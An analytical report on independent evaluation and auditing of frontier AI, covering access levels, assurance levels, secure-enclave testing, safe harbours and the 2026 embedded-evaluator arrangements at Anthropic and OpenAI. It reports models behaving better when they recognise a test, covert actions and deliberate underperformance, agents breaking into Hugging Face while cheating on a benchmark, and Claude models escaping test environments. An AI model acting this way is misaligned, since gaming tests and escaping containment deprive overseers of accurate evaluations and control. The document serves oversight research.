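The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own association, released a standard for independent evaluations at its launch event, which listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, Transluce, the policy research institute RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). An association could strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations, because a developer can easily replace one evaluator that objects to its terms but would struggle to replace all of them if they insisted on the same minimum terms.

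AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing and does no audits itself. Its founder is Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the paper sets out principles for audits, along with levels of assurance that depend on how much an auditor gets to see. It asks auditors to cover four kinds of harm:

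- deliberate misuse;
- harmful behaviour that nobody intended;
- failure to protect sensitive data, including the model itself;
- social effects, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a model.

It also wants them to examine both the company and the model, since a change to the instructions a company gives its model can make an earlier test out of date. The article's main complaint is fair. AVERI has described what good audits look like but has not settled who will carry them out, or on what basis.

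### The 2023 consortium proposal

Before most of these bodies existed, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan et al., 2023) proposed one organisation to do nearly all of this work. The consortium would act as an intermediary between developers, evaluators and governments, set standards quickly, and advise regulators, including on which evaluators were competent.

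Their main worry was a race to the bottom. If developers choose their evaluators, the least demanding ones get the most work. Evaluators that expect to lose business by finding problems will look less hard and find fewer. Scrutiny then seems unnecessary, and companies invest less in it.

The consortium would break this cycle by taking the choice away from developers. A company would apply before training a new model, and the consortium would decide whether the model was at the frontier, based mainly on the amount of computing power involved. Frontier models would be red-teamed continuously during training, because nobody would know in advance which dangerous abilities might appear. The consortium would then assign each risk to a certified evaluator at a fixed price, and each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the model. Ideally the developer would not know who had evaluated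 its model, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that evaluators could stay anonymous in such a small field.

According to the paper, companies like Scale AI were unlikely to be certified for frontier models. The paper found little about large-scale risks in Scale's platform, which rated models on qualities such as creativity, reasoning and factual accuracy. Such firms could still test the much larger number of models behind the frontier.

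Several parts of this plan now exist, in separate organisations.

| Proposed function | Nearest counterpart in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Warn others about dangerous capabilities | Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Evaluators and governments are not parties to it |
| Give evaluators a place to share methods | AI Evaluator Forum | Any power over developers |
| Set common standards | Guidance from the government institutes' network; the AI Evaluator Forum's standard; AVERI's work | One standard that everybody has to follow |
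| Certify evaluators | Independent verification organizations under new laws | A single international scheme |
| Assign evaluators at fixed prices | None among these bodies | Developers still choose |
| Coordinate a pause when a test reveals a danger | None among these bodies | Each developer decides for itself |

Most of the parts that exist require little from developers. Nobody has built the parts that would take decisions away from developers, which were the ones meant to stop the race to the bottom. Developers' resistance may not be the only reason. The proposal acknowledges that fixed prices might break competition law, and it leaves open the question of funding.

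Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a more modest alternative: a government institute could negotiate access for an evaluator. The evaluator would then depend less on the company's goodwill, and the government could see the contracts and check whether anyone was testing for the right risks. This would need no new international body, but an institute that relies on voluntary access would have limited bargaining power.

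### Who should write the tests?

Somebody also has to develop the tests, and it need not be whoever runs them. In their January 2025 memo, published by the Oxford Martin School, Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements:

- **A government institute works alone.** It can use classified information and is independent of companies, but the work is expensive and does nothing to build up other evaluators.
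- **A government institute hires contractors.** It gains specialist knowledge and keeps control, at the price of more coordination.
- **An outside organisation works on a grant.** It can experiment, and several groups can replicate each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
- **The AI company does it.** The company has the expertise and can do it cheaply, but has an interest in a test that its models will pass.

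In the memo, the choice among them depends first on who is able to develop the test and then on who ought to. Developing it takes expertise, money, access to the model and, for some subjects, security clearance. Among those who are able, the best choice depends on how urgent the test is, how independent its developer needs to be, and whether anyone else could tell if the test did not work.

A human uplift study would be a suitable way to test whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon using information that is already public. Government institutes, universities, nonprofits and companies could all develop such a study, because it requires a lot of knowledge of biology but relatively little of machine learning, involves no classified information, and works through the model's ordinary interface. But the potential harm is very large and would fall mostly on people outside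 the AI company, which counts against relying on that company alone. It also helps to have several groups trying different approaches, because there are many routes to a weapon and nobody is sure which are most plausible. The memo therefore recommends that governments fund a number of outside organisations, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

The answer changes if the question is whether the model can give detailed instructions for an *advanced* weapon, and testers need deep access to the model to find out. The test designers may then need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, and the memo assigns the work to government. The answer also changes if the company plans to let anyone download the model, because test designers then need to be able to retrain it, as an attacker could. OpenAI faced this difficulty with gpt-oss and handled it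 by doing the work itself and asking outsiders to review it.

The memo's reasoning seems sound, but it probably understates the difficulty of uplift studies. According to the memo, they should be relatively cheap to develop. However, running one also requires recruiting and supervising participants, and UK AISI reserves such studies for its slowest and most demanding tier.

SecureBio's virology test is close to what the memo recommends. An outside nonprofit developed it with a grant, and safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. The grant came through the AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists set up, rather than from a government. OpenAI includes the test among the outside evaluations that supplement its own.

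### Shared networks and shared views

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also criticised the evaluators. They listed six organisations that were evaluating large-scale AI risks in September 2023, and judged that only RAND had a strong record of objective research and that the others had strong ties to the companies whose systems they tested. They feared that these ties would lead evaluators to neglect some risks, such as AI concentrating economic and political power in a few hands. They also thought that the way companies granted access favoured people who already had friends at those companies.

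The paper offers little evidence for the charge. It lists AI companies as partners of only one evaluator, the group that became METR, and gives the partners of four others as unknown. The charge must therefore rest largely on personal ties, which the paper does not document, though some are easy to find. The founders of METR and AVERI came from OpenAI. The contributors to the Oxford memo include a former OpenAI researcher and people from Apollo, SecureBio and UK AISI. The Apollo contributor also co-wrote the consortium paper that makes the criticism.

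The usual reply, which the consortium paper also makes in a footnote, is that the necessary skills are scarce. Testing for new dangers is hard technical work, and the people who can do it often know each other. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. A rule against hiring anyone with ties to a developer would exclude many of the most capable testers. Former employees also don't necessarily favour their old employer; Barnes left OpenAI partly because she disagreed with it so openly.

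This is a good answer to the suspicion that evaluators go easy on their friends, but it is less convincing as an explanation of which risks they study. METR works on loss of control, Apollo on scheming, SecureBio on pathogens and Irregular on hacking, which are largely the risks that developers' own safety teams worry about. These may be the right priorities. But studying whether AI is concentrating economic power would require economists and political scientists, and a shortage of machine-learning experts does not explain why so few of them work in this field.

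Shared views also reduce the value of a second opinion, because evaluators who learned the same methods from the same people are likely to overlook the same problems.

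## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

An outside evaluator's access limits which problems it can find. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, defines the three usual grades of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, fuller documentation, or the ability to train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training data and the design records.

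People use these labels loosely, so a reader needs details of the access to know how much an evaluator saw. For example, Hurel and colleagues count a model's unedited written reasoning as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it under an audit with "black-box" access.

### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with access only to the public interface can test how the released product responds to prompts. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard fails, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it holds, because the evaluator can try only a limited number of prompts. The evaluator also may not know whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

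Evaluators can measure how much a model's safeguards achieve by comparing versions with and without them. But a poor score from the version without safeguards could still mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but did not use it.

Evaluators may also ask for the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model starts its answer to a question with a dangerous word 1% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that word, while one who can read the probabilities sees the 1% immediately. Developers have a reason to refuse, because rivals can use these probabilities to work out parts of a model's design.

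The reasoning a model writes before answering can help evaluators tell whether it misled someone deliberately or by mistake. But some developers supply only a summary of that reasoning, and a model may act on things it never writes down.

An evaluator needs access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to look for patterns that may indicate deception even when the text looks innocent. An evaluator who can also change the weights can test how easily an attacker could retrain the model to drop its safeguards. Neither kind of access shows what the company trained the model on or whether customers will get the same model.

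Access to training data helps evaluators tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing is less impressive to someone who knows that people have posted many TikZ animals online and that GPT-4 may have trained on them. Evaluators can also learn about the company from other records. Records of computing use may reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and release checklists show which checks staff recorded before a launch.

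Interviews help auditors find out whether staff follow the written procedure. They are probably easier to arrange for evaluators who work inside a company, which Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to allow in September 2026. Even then, auditors depend on what staff know and are willing to say.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing models through their public interfaces has become less reliable because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators now need to see inside models to deal with this "evaluation awareness".

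The best evidence comes from an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, then edited its written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% figure would not have known that the rate nearly doubled without those passages. Nobody could run this experiment through an ordinary interface, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

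Evaluators who read a model's reasoning can also miss evaluation awareness. Anthropic used tools that interpret activations to look for this awareness in Mythos Preview, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

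Apollo therefore wants evaluators to get, as a minimum:

- the model's raw reasoning;
- the ability to train the model further;
- versions with reduced safeguards;
- the model's activations.

Apollo asks developers to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access as their own testers, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. For example, if a developer has a tool for making a model less aware of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent.

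Apollo overstates its case when it tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The o3 experiment covered one model and one kind of misbehaviour. A test of virology knowledge may be much less vulnerable, because awareness would distort the result only if the model deliberately underperformed. Apollo also specialises in detecting deception, the work that most needs access beyond black-box testing. But equal access for inside and outside testers is a reasonable demand. If a developer needed to look inside a model to conclude that it was safe, outsiders can't properly check that conclusion without looking inside too.

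### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence to place in an audit. Each level requires more access and more time than the one below.

| Level | Duration | What auditors get | Example of a conclusion | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | An interface to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, control over filters, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
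| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
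| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and, with some investment, reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

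Readers could easily put too much weight on an AAL-1 result, because auditors at that level accept most of the company's statements without checking them. If Apollo is right, an AAL-1 finding that a model is not deceptive is weaker still, because the auditors do not see activations. Starting at AAL-2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed, and they use its internals to look for deliberate underperformance.

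The scale ranks audits by what goes into them, so a careless auditor with full access could still do worse than a skilled one with little. But it helps readers quickly tell a brief test from a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues also want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

### The evaluators' own standard

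The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for independent evaluations. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to the *November 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, whose staff contributed to the standard. Brundage and colleagues write that under AEF-1, payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

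One condition of AEF-1 is that evaluators obtain sufficient access and resources. SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, meets this condition by testing pre-release versions as close as possible to the one the developer plans to deploy, with the same tools and reasoning settings. Such versions are right for predicting how the product will behave, but not for finding the model's limits. SecureBio has published some of its reports independently of developers, including one on GPT-5.5.

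Evaluators can adopt AEF-1, but a small organisation that needs early access to do its job may find it hard to turn down work that falls short of the standard.

### Secrets on both sides

Deeper access puts the developer's model weights at risk, which may have cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, while evaluators still need to protect their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* describes this conflict using sets. P(D) is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R(D) is the information it requires. P(E) and R(E) are the equivalents for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P(D) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(D) are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs information the other wants to withhold.

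Developers want to know that an evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting confidential material. They don't usually need the test questions for this, but the obvious way to check is to watch the evaluation, which reveals them. An ordinary interface exposes the questions anyway, because they arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. Some developers offer to retain no data, but evaluators may have no way to verify this. For this reason, the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back its fully private set.

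Test questions can leak into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models examined. Knowing the test method can also be enough for a company to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers knew the conditions of the American emissions test and wrote software that recognised them from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran cleanly during the test and polluted more on the road. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

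Keeping evaluators' methods from the developer can also make an evaluation less thorough. After METR's predecessor tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. The mutual-privacy paper argues that developers can offer much of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Evaluators may still waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they keep more of their independence.

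The paper discusses three solutions. A trusted intermediary requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control. Cryptography might let one side prove facts to the other without revealing the underlying information, but existing schemes protect the model and assume that the developer can see the whole audit. The third option, special hardware, has made the most visible progress since the paper came out.

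### Testing inside a sealed machine

A secure enclave is a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, a test runs as follows:

1. One side starts an enclave, usually at a cloud provider.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it. Both sides compare this with the software they agreed to use.
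3. The developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, provided that these use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with the UK institute and Anthropic. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took less than two hours after setup. However, the model, GPT-2, and the biology dataset that supplied the questions were both already public, so there was nothing secret to protect.

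The 2026 pilot tested a real confidential model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with confidential questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI staff encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's institute ran its own private set of questions. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing figures from Nvidia, which makes the chips. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

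The protection was incomplete. Gemini relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect or restrict all of it. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not conspire against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that using this service requires evaluators to trust the company more. The arrangement seems to protect well against accidental leaks, but it gives less reassurance to someone who suspects Google of wanting to cheat.

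MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that the partners published their method for keeping the questions secret but did not publish a score for Gemini.

### Guarding the model

Hurel and colleagues deal mainly with the developer's side of the problem. Their report, which Google supported, draws on workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. They rate each type of access against risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords.

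The report rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, because an attacker could use it to make lasting changes that affect every user. Ordinary querying is among the safest, though someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model on them. The ratings are a rough guide, and most of the report's real-world examples are hacks or leaks that didn't involve an evaluator. The closest case is LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023. That case is a reason for caution, but it isn't much evidence that professional evaluators leak.

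The report recommends three kinds of control:

- **Technical controls** include passwords that expire automatically, hardware security keys, secure enclaves, and work environments from which nobody can export data.
- **Procedural controls** include vetting evaluators' staff, logging their sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries.
- **Contractual controls** include duties to destroy data afterwards, to report breaches, and to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours.

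These controls would make developers more willing to give evaluators access, but some would add to evaluators' problems. A developer that logs sessions and reviews queries can see the test questions. Vetting and security training also take money and time, which large evaluators can spare more easily than small ones.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential information but takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. A few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and give their colleagues only the conclusions. This protects the developer well, but the rest of the team has to trust the few who saw the evidence.

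### Testing without an invitation

Everything so far applies to evaluators that a developer has agreed to work with. Anyone else who tests a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, because a test of whether a model will help with a crime looks much like an attempt to commit one. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) asked developers for two commitments, a legal safe harbour and a technical one. These would protect researchers from being sued or losing their accounts for their work if they acted in good faith and followed rules on disclosing what they found. The paper also proposed that people outside the company help decide who qualified, so that developers could not favour sympathetic researchers.

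Developers have mostly responded with programmes they control. In August 2024 Anthropic offered rewards for attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, at first by invitation only. OpenAI's 2025 programme, which rewarded attacks on GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, admitted vetted applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Such programmes find real flaws and pay the people who find them, but they do little for researchers who want to study questions the company did not ask and publish the answers.

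Bommasani and colleagues told California's governor that safe harbours for outside evaluators could increase transparency. Brundage and colleagues also favour them, provided auditors follow established good practice and nobody escapes liability for actual harm. Those conditions are sensible, but "established good practice" could exclude newcomers if existing evaluators define it. A company may also want to monitor researchers to check that they stay within the safe harbour, and it would then see their questions.

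### The social-media precedent

Academics who study social media have already tried several ways to get access to a powerful company's private data. In 2018, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to give outside researchers access to Facebook data on elections and democracy. Under their plan, academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would have no right to approve the papers.

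Facebook did not release the main dataset until 2020, largely because of concerns about users' privacy. An Italian researcher noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published, and in 2021 the company admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it had not been able to classify. The researchers' freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers could not make up for incomplete data. An AI evaluator is in the same position if it cannot confirm which version of a model it has.

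Facebook's parent company, Meta, then worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 American election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers, but only Meta's staff could handle the raw data. One experiment gave consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one and found no significant effect on political polarisation over three months. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm during the experiment, so the comparison may not have reflected how the feed normally worked.

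The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model for future collaborations. Meta's staff knew what data existed and the outsiders did not, so the company influenced which questions the outsiders could think to ask. Wagner's criticism also applies to AI evaluators, who cannot request records or internal tools they have never heard of.

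The European Union has since made access a legal right. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for non-public data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to provide the data. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, so there has been little time to see how well they work. A separate provision covers public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to such data.

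The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is much vaguer. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to model internals where appropriate. The Code does not define what is appropriate, so evaluators still have to negotiate that with the developer.

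## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can use internal tools, talk to some staff and examine unreleased models. No law required this, so each company negotiated its own terms with each evaluator. Those terms determine which problems an evaluator can find and how much of what it finds becomes public.

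### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic, a French technology site. Amodei said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge the same day. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. A few days later OpenAI said evaluators should also have "editorial independence".

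Both companies had recently lost control of some of their models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Claude models had escaped from test environments that Anthropic believed it had sealed, and had entered the systems of real organisations.

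Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because it takes place shortly before a model's release and this behaviour arose much earlier in development. Like METR, Apollo worries about models that only the company is using, which might, for example, try to corrupt their own successors. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing a model through an interface cannot show whether those procedures are adequate. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it was arguing for work that it wanted to do, but its point about procedures seems hard to dispute.

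On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of four safety measures. NPR reports that one measure is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. It also commits companies to much less than Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could arguably comply by hiring an auditor who never enters its offices.

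In September a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out their own conditions for working inside the companies. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies, and be protected from retaliation. It also argues that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses.

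### Anthropic chooses Accenture

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic chose does not fit that last condition well. In September it named Faculty, an AI company that the consulting firm Accenture had bought earlier in the year. Faculty is to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave in line with human values. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In October Reuters reported that the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

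Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, and Accenture would know this without Anthropic mentioning it.

Anthropic also pays for the work. The company says it will fund Accenture directly "given the importance and urgency of this work", and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources (CNBC, 2026). Yet according to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

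Accenture is a very large firm, so losing one contract would hurt it far less than losing a main client would hurt a small evaluator. The fee alone may therefore not make Accenture dependent on Anthropic. The joint business group is the bigger problem, because Accenture would still have an interest in Claude's reputation if someone else paid for the evaluation.

### Who controls the reports

Before the pledges, developers usually had some control over what evaluators published about unreleased models. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR later assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

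METR had tried a better arrangement that spring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still can't see what was removed, but they learn whether METR thinks it was important to its conclusions.

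The pledges seemed to promise more than this. Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and that both were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had changed.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the embedded teams, but this would let the company see the evaluators' methods and would probably discourage staff from speaking frankly. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems reasonable.

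Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

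These replies do not refute much of the original story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators' reports. OpenAI's answer depends on how it defines confidential information, and the contract excerpts it published in 2025 define the term broadly. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

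Extending the earlier example, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 safety claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. Suppose an embedded evaluator still passes 95% of the true claims, but its deeper access lets it catch 80% of the false ones. It then passes 760 true claims and 40 false ones, so a reader can be 95% confident in a claim that passes.

Suppose the company can keep half of the bad findings out of the published reports, and readers mistake the redacted reports for passes. The number of false claims that appear to pass rises from 40 to 120, and readers' confidence should fall to about 86%, barely above the 85% warranted by the developer's own report. If the evaluator is allowed to say that redactions affected its conclusions, readers can set those 80 reports aside and trust the rest as much as before.

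### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. They have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as the Anthropic staff who assess the risks of its models. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend.

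A few categories are off limits, including customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of the models. Anthropic protects the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its analysis of the level of risk, particular incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. As written, these terms come close to what Amodei promised.

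The six also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents most of METR's experts from checking the team's reasoning before METR publishes it.

Not every evaluator gets these terms. Clubic describes three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication |
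|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic grants for a specific investigation | Only with Anthropic's agreement |
| 2 | Broader | Free, apart from redactions in the agreed categories |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Free, apart from redactions in the agreed categories |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Newer partners start with less access and less freedom while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep information confidential and have the necessary skills.

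It makes sense for Anthropic to start cautiously with an evaluator it doesn't know, but evaluators at the first level need Anthropic's good opinion to move up, and Anthropic will judge them partly on their early reports. The evaluators with the least freedom to publish therefore also have the most reason to be agreeable. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its promotion criteria and letting someone else apply them.

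Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic because both have close links to the AI safety movement. METR refuses payment from developers, but this addresses concerns about money better than concerns about shared views. Still, a team that shares a developer's views and has nearly complete access will probably find more than an unconnected team with very little access.

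### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. According to CNBC, a spokesperson said in October that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and said at the time that it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts.

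Both explanations may be true, since an employee could break a rule about sensitive information by giving an evaluator something useful. The public does not know what the three shared or what the rules said, so it cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary policy or punished them for being too helpful.

The effect on other employees is much the same whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is secondhand, and he has a grievance, but it isn't surprising that people become careful after three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over information. An embedded evaluator relies on staff to point out what it would otherwise miss, so such caution could seriously weaken its work.

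In a post that the AI newsletter thezvi reproduces, Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The company tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

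**Apollo Research** is to send six people for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. The investigation has four parts:

- whether training rewards subversion;
- whether demanding tests can provoke it;
- whether it has happened while OpenAI was using the models internally;
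- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo's access should include relevant code and data, records of training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question versions of a model saved partway through training. Apollo plans two public reports.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. The scope of a second assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves, has not yet been agreed.

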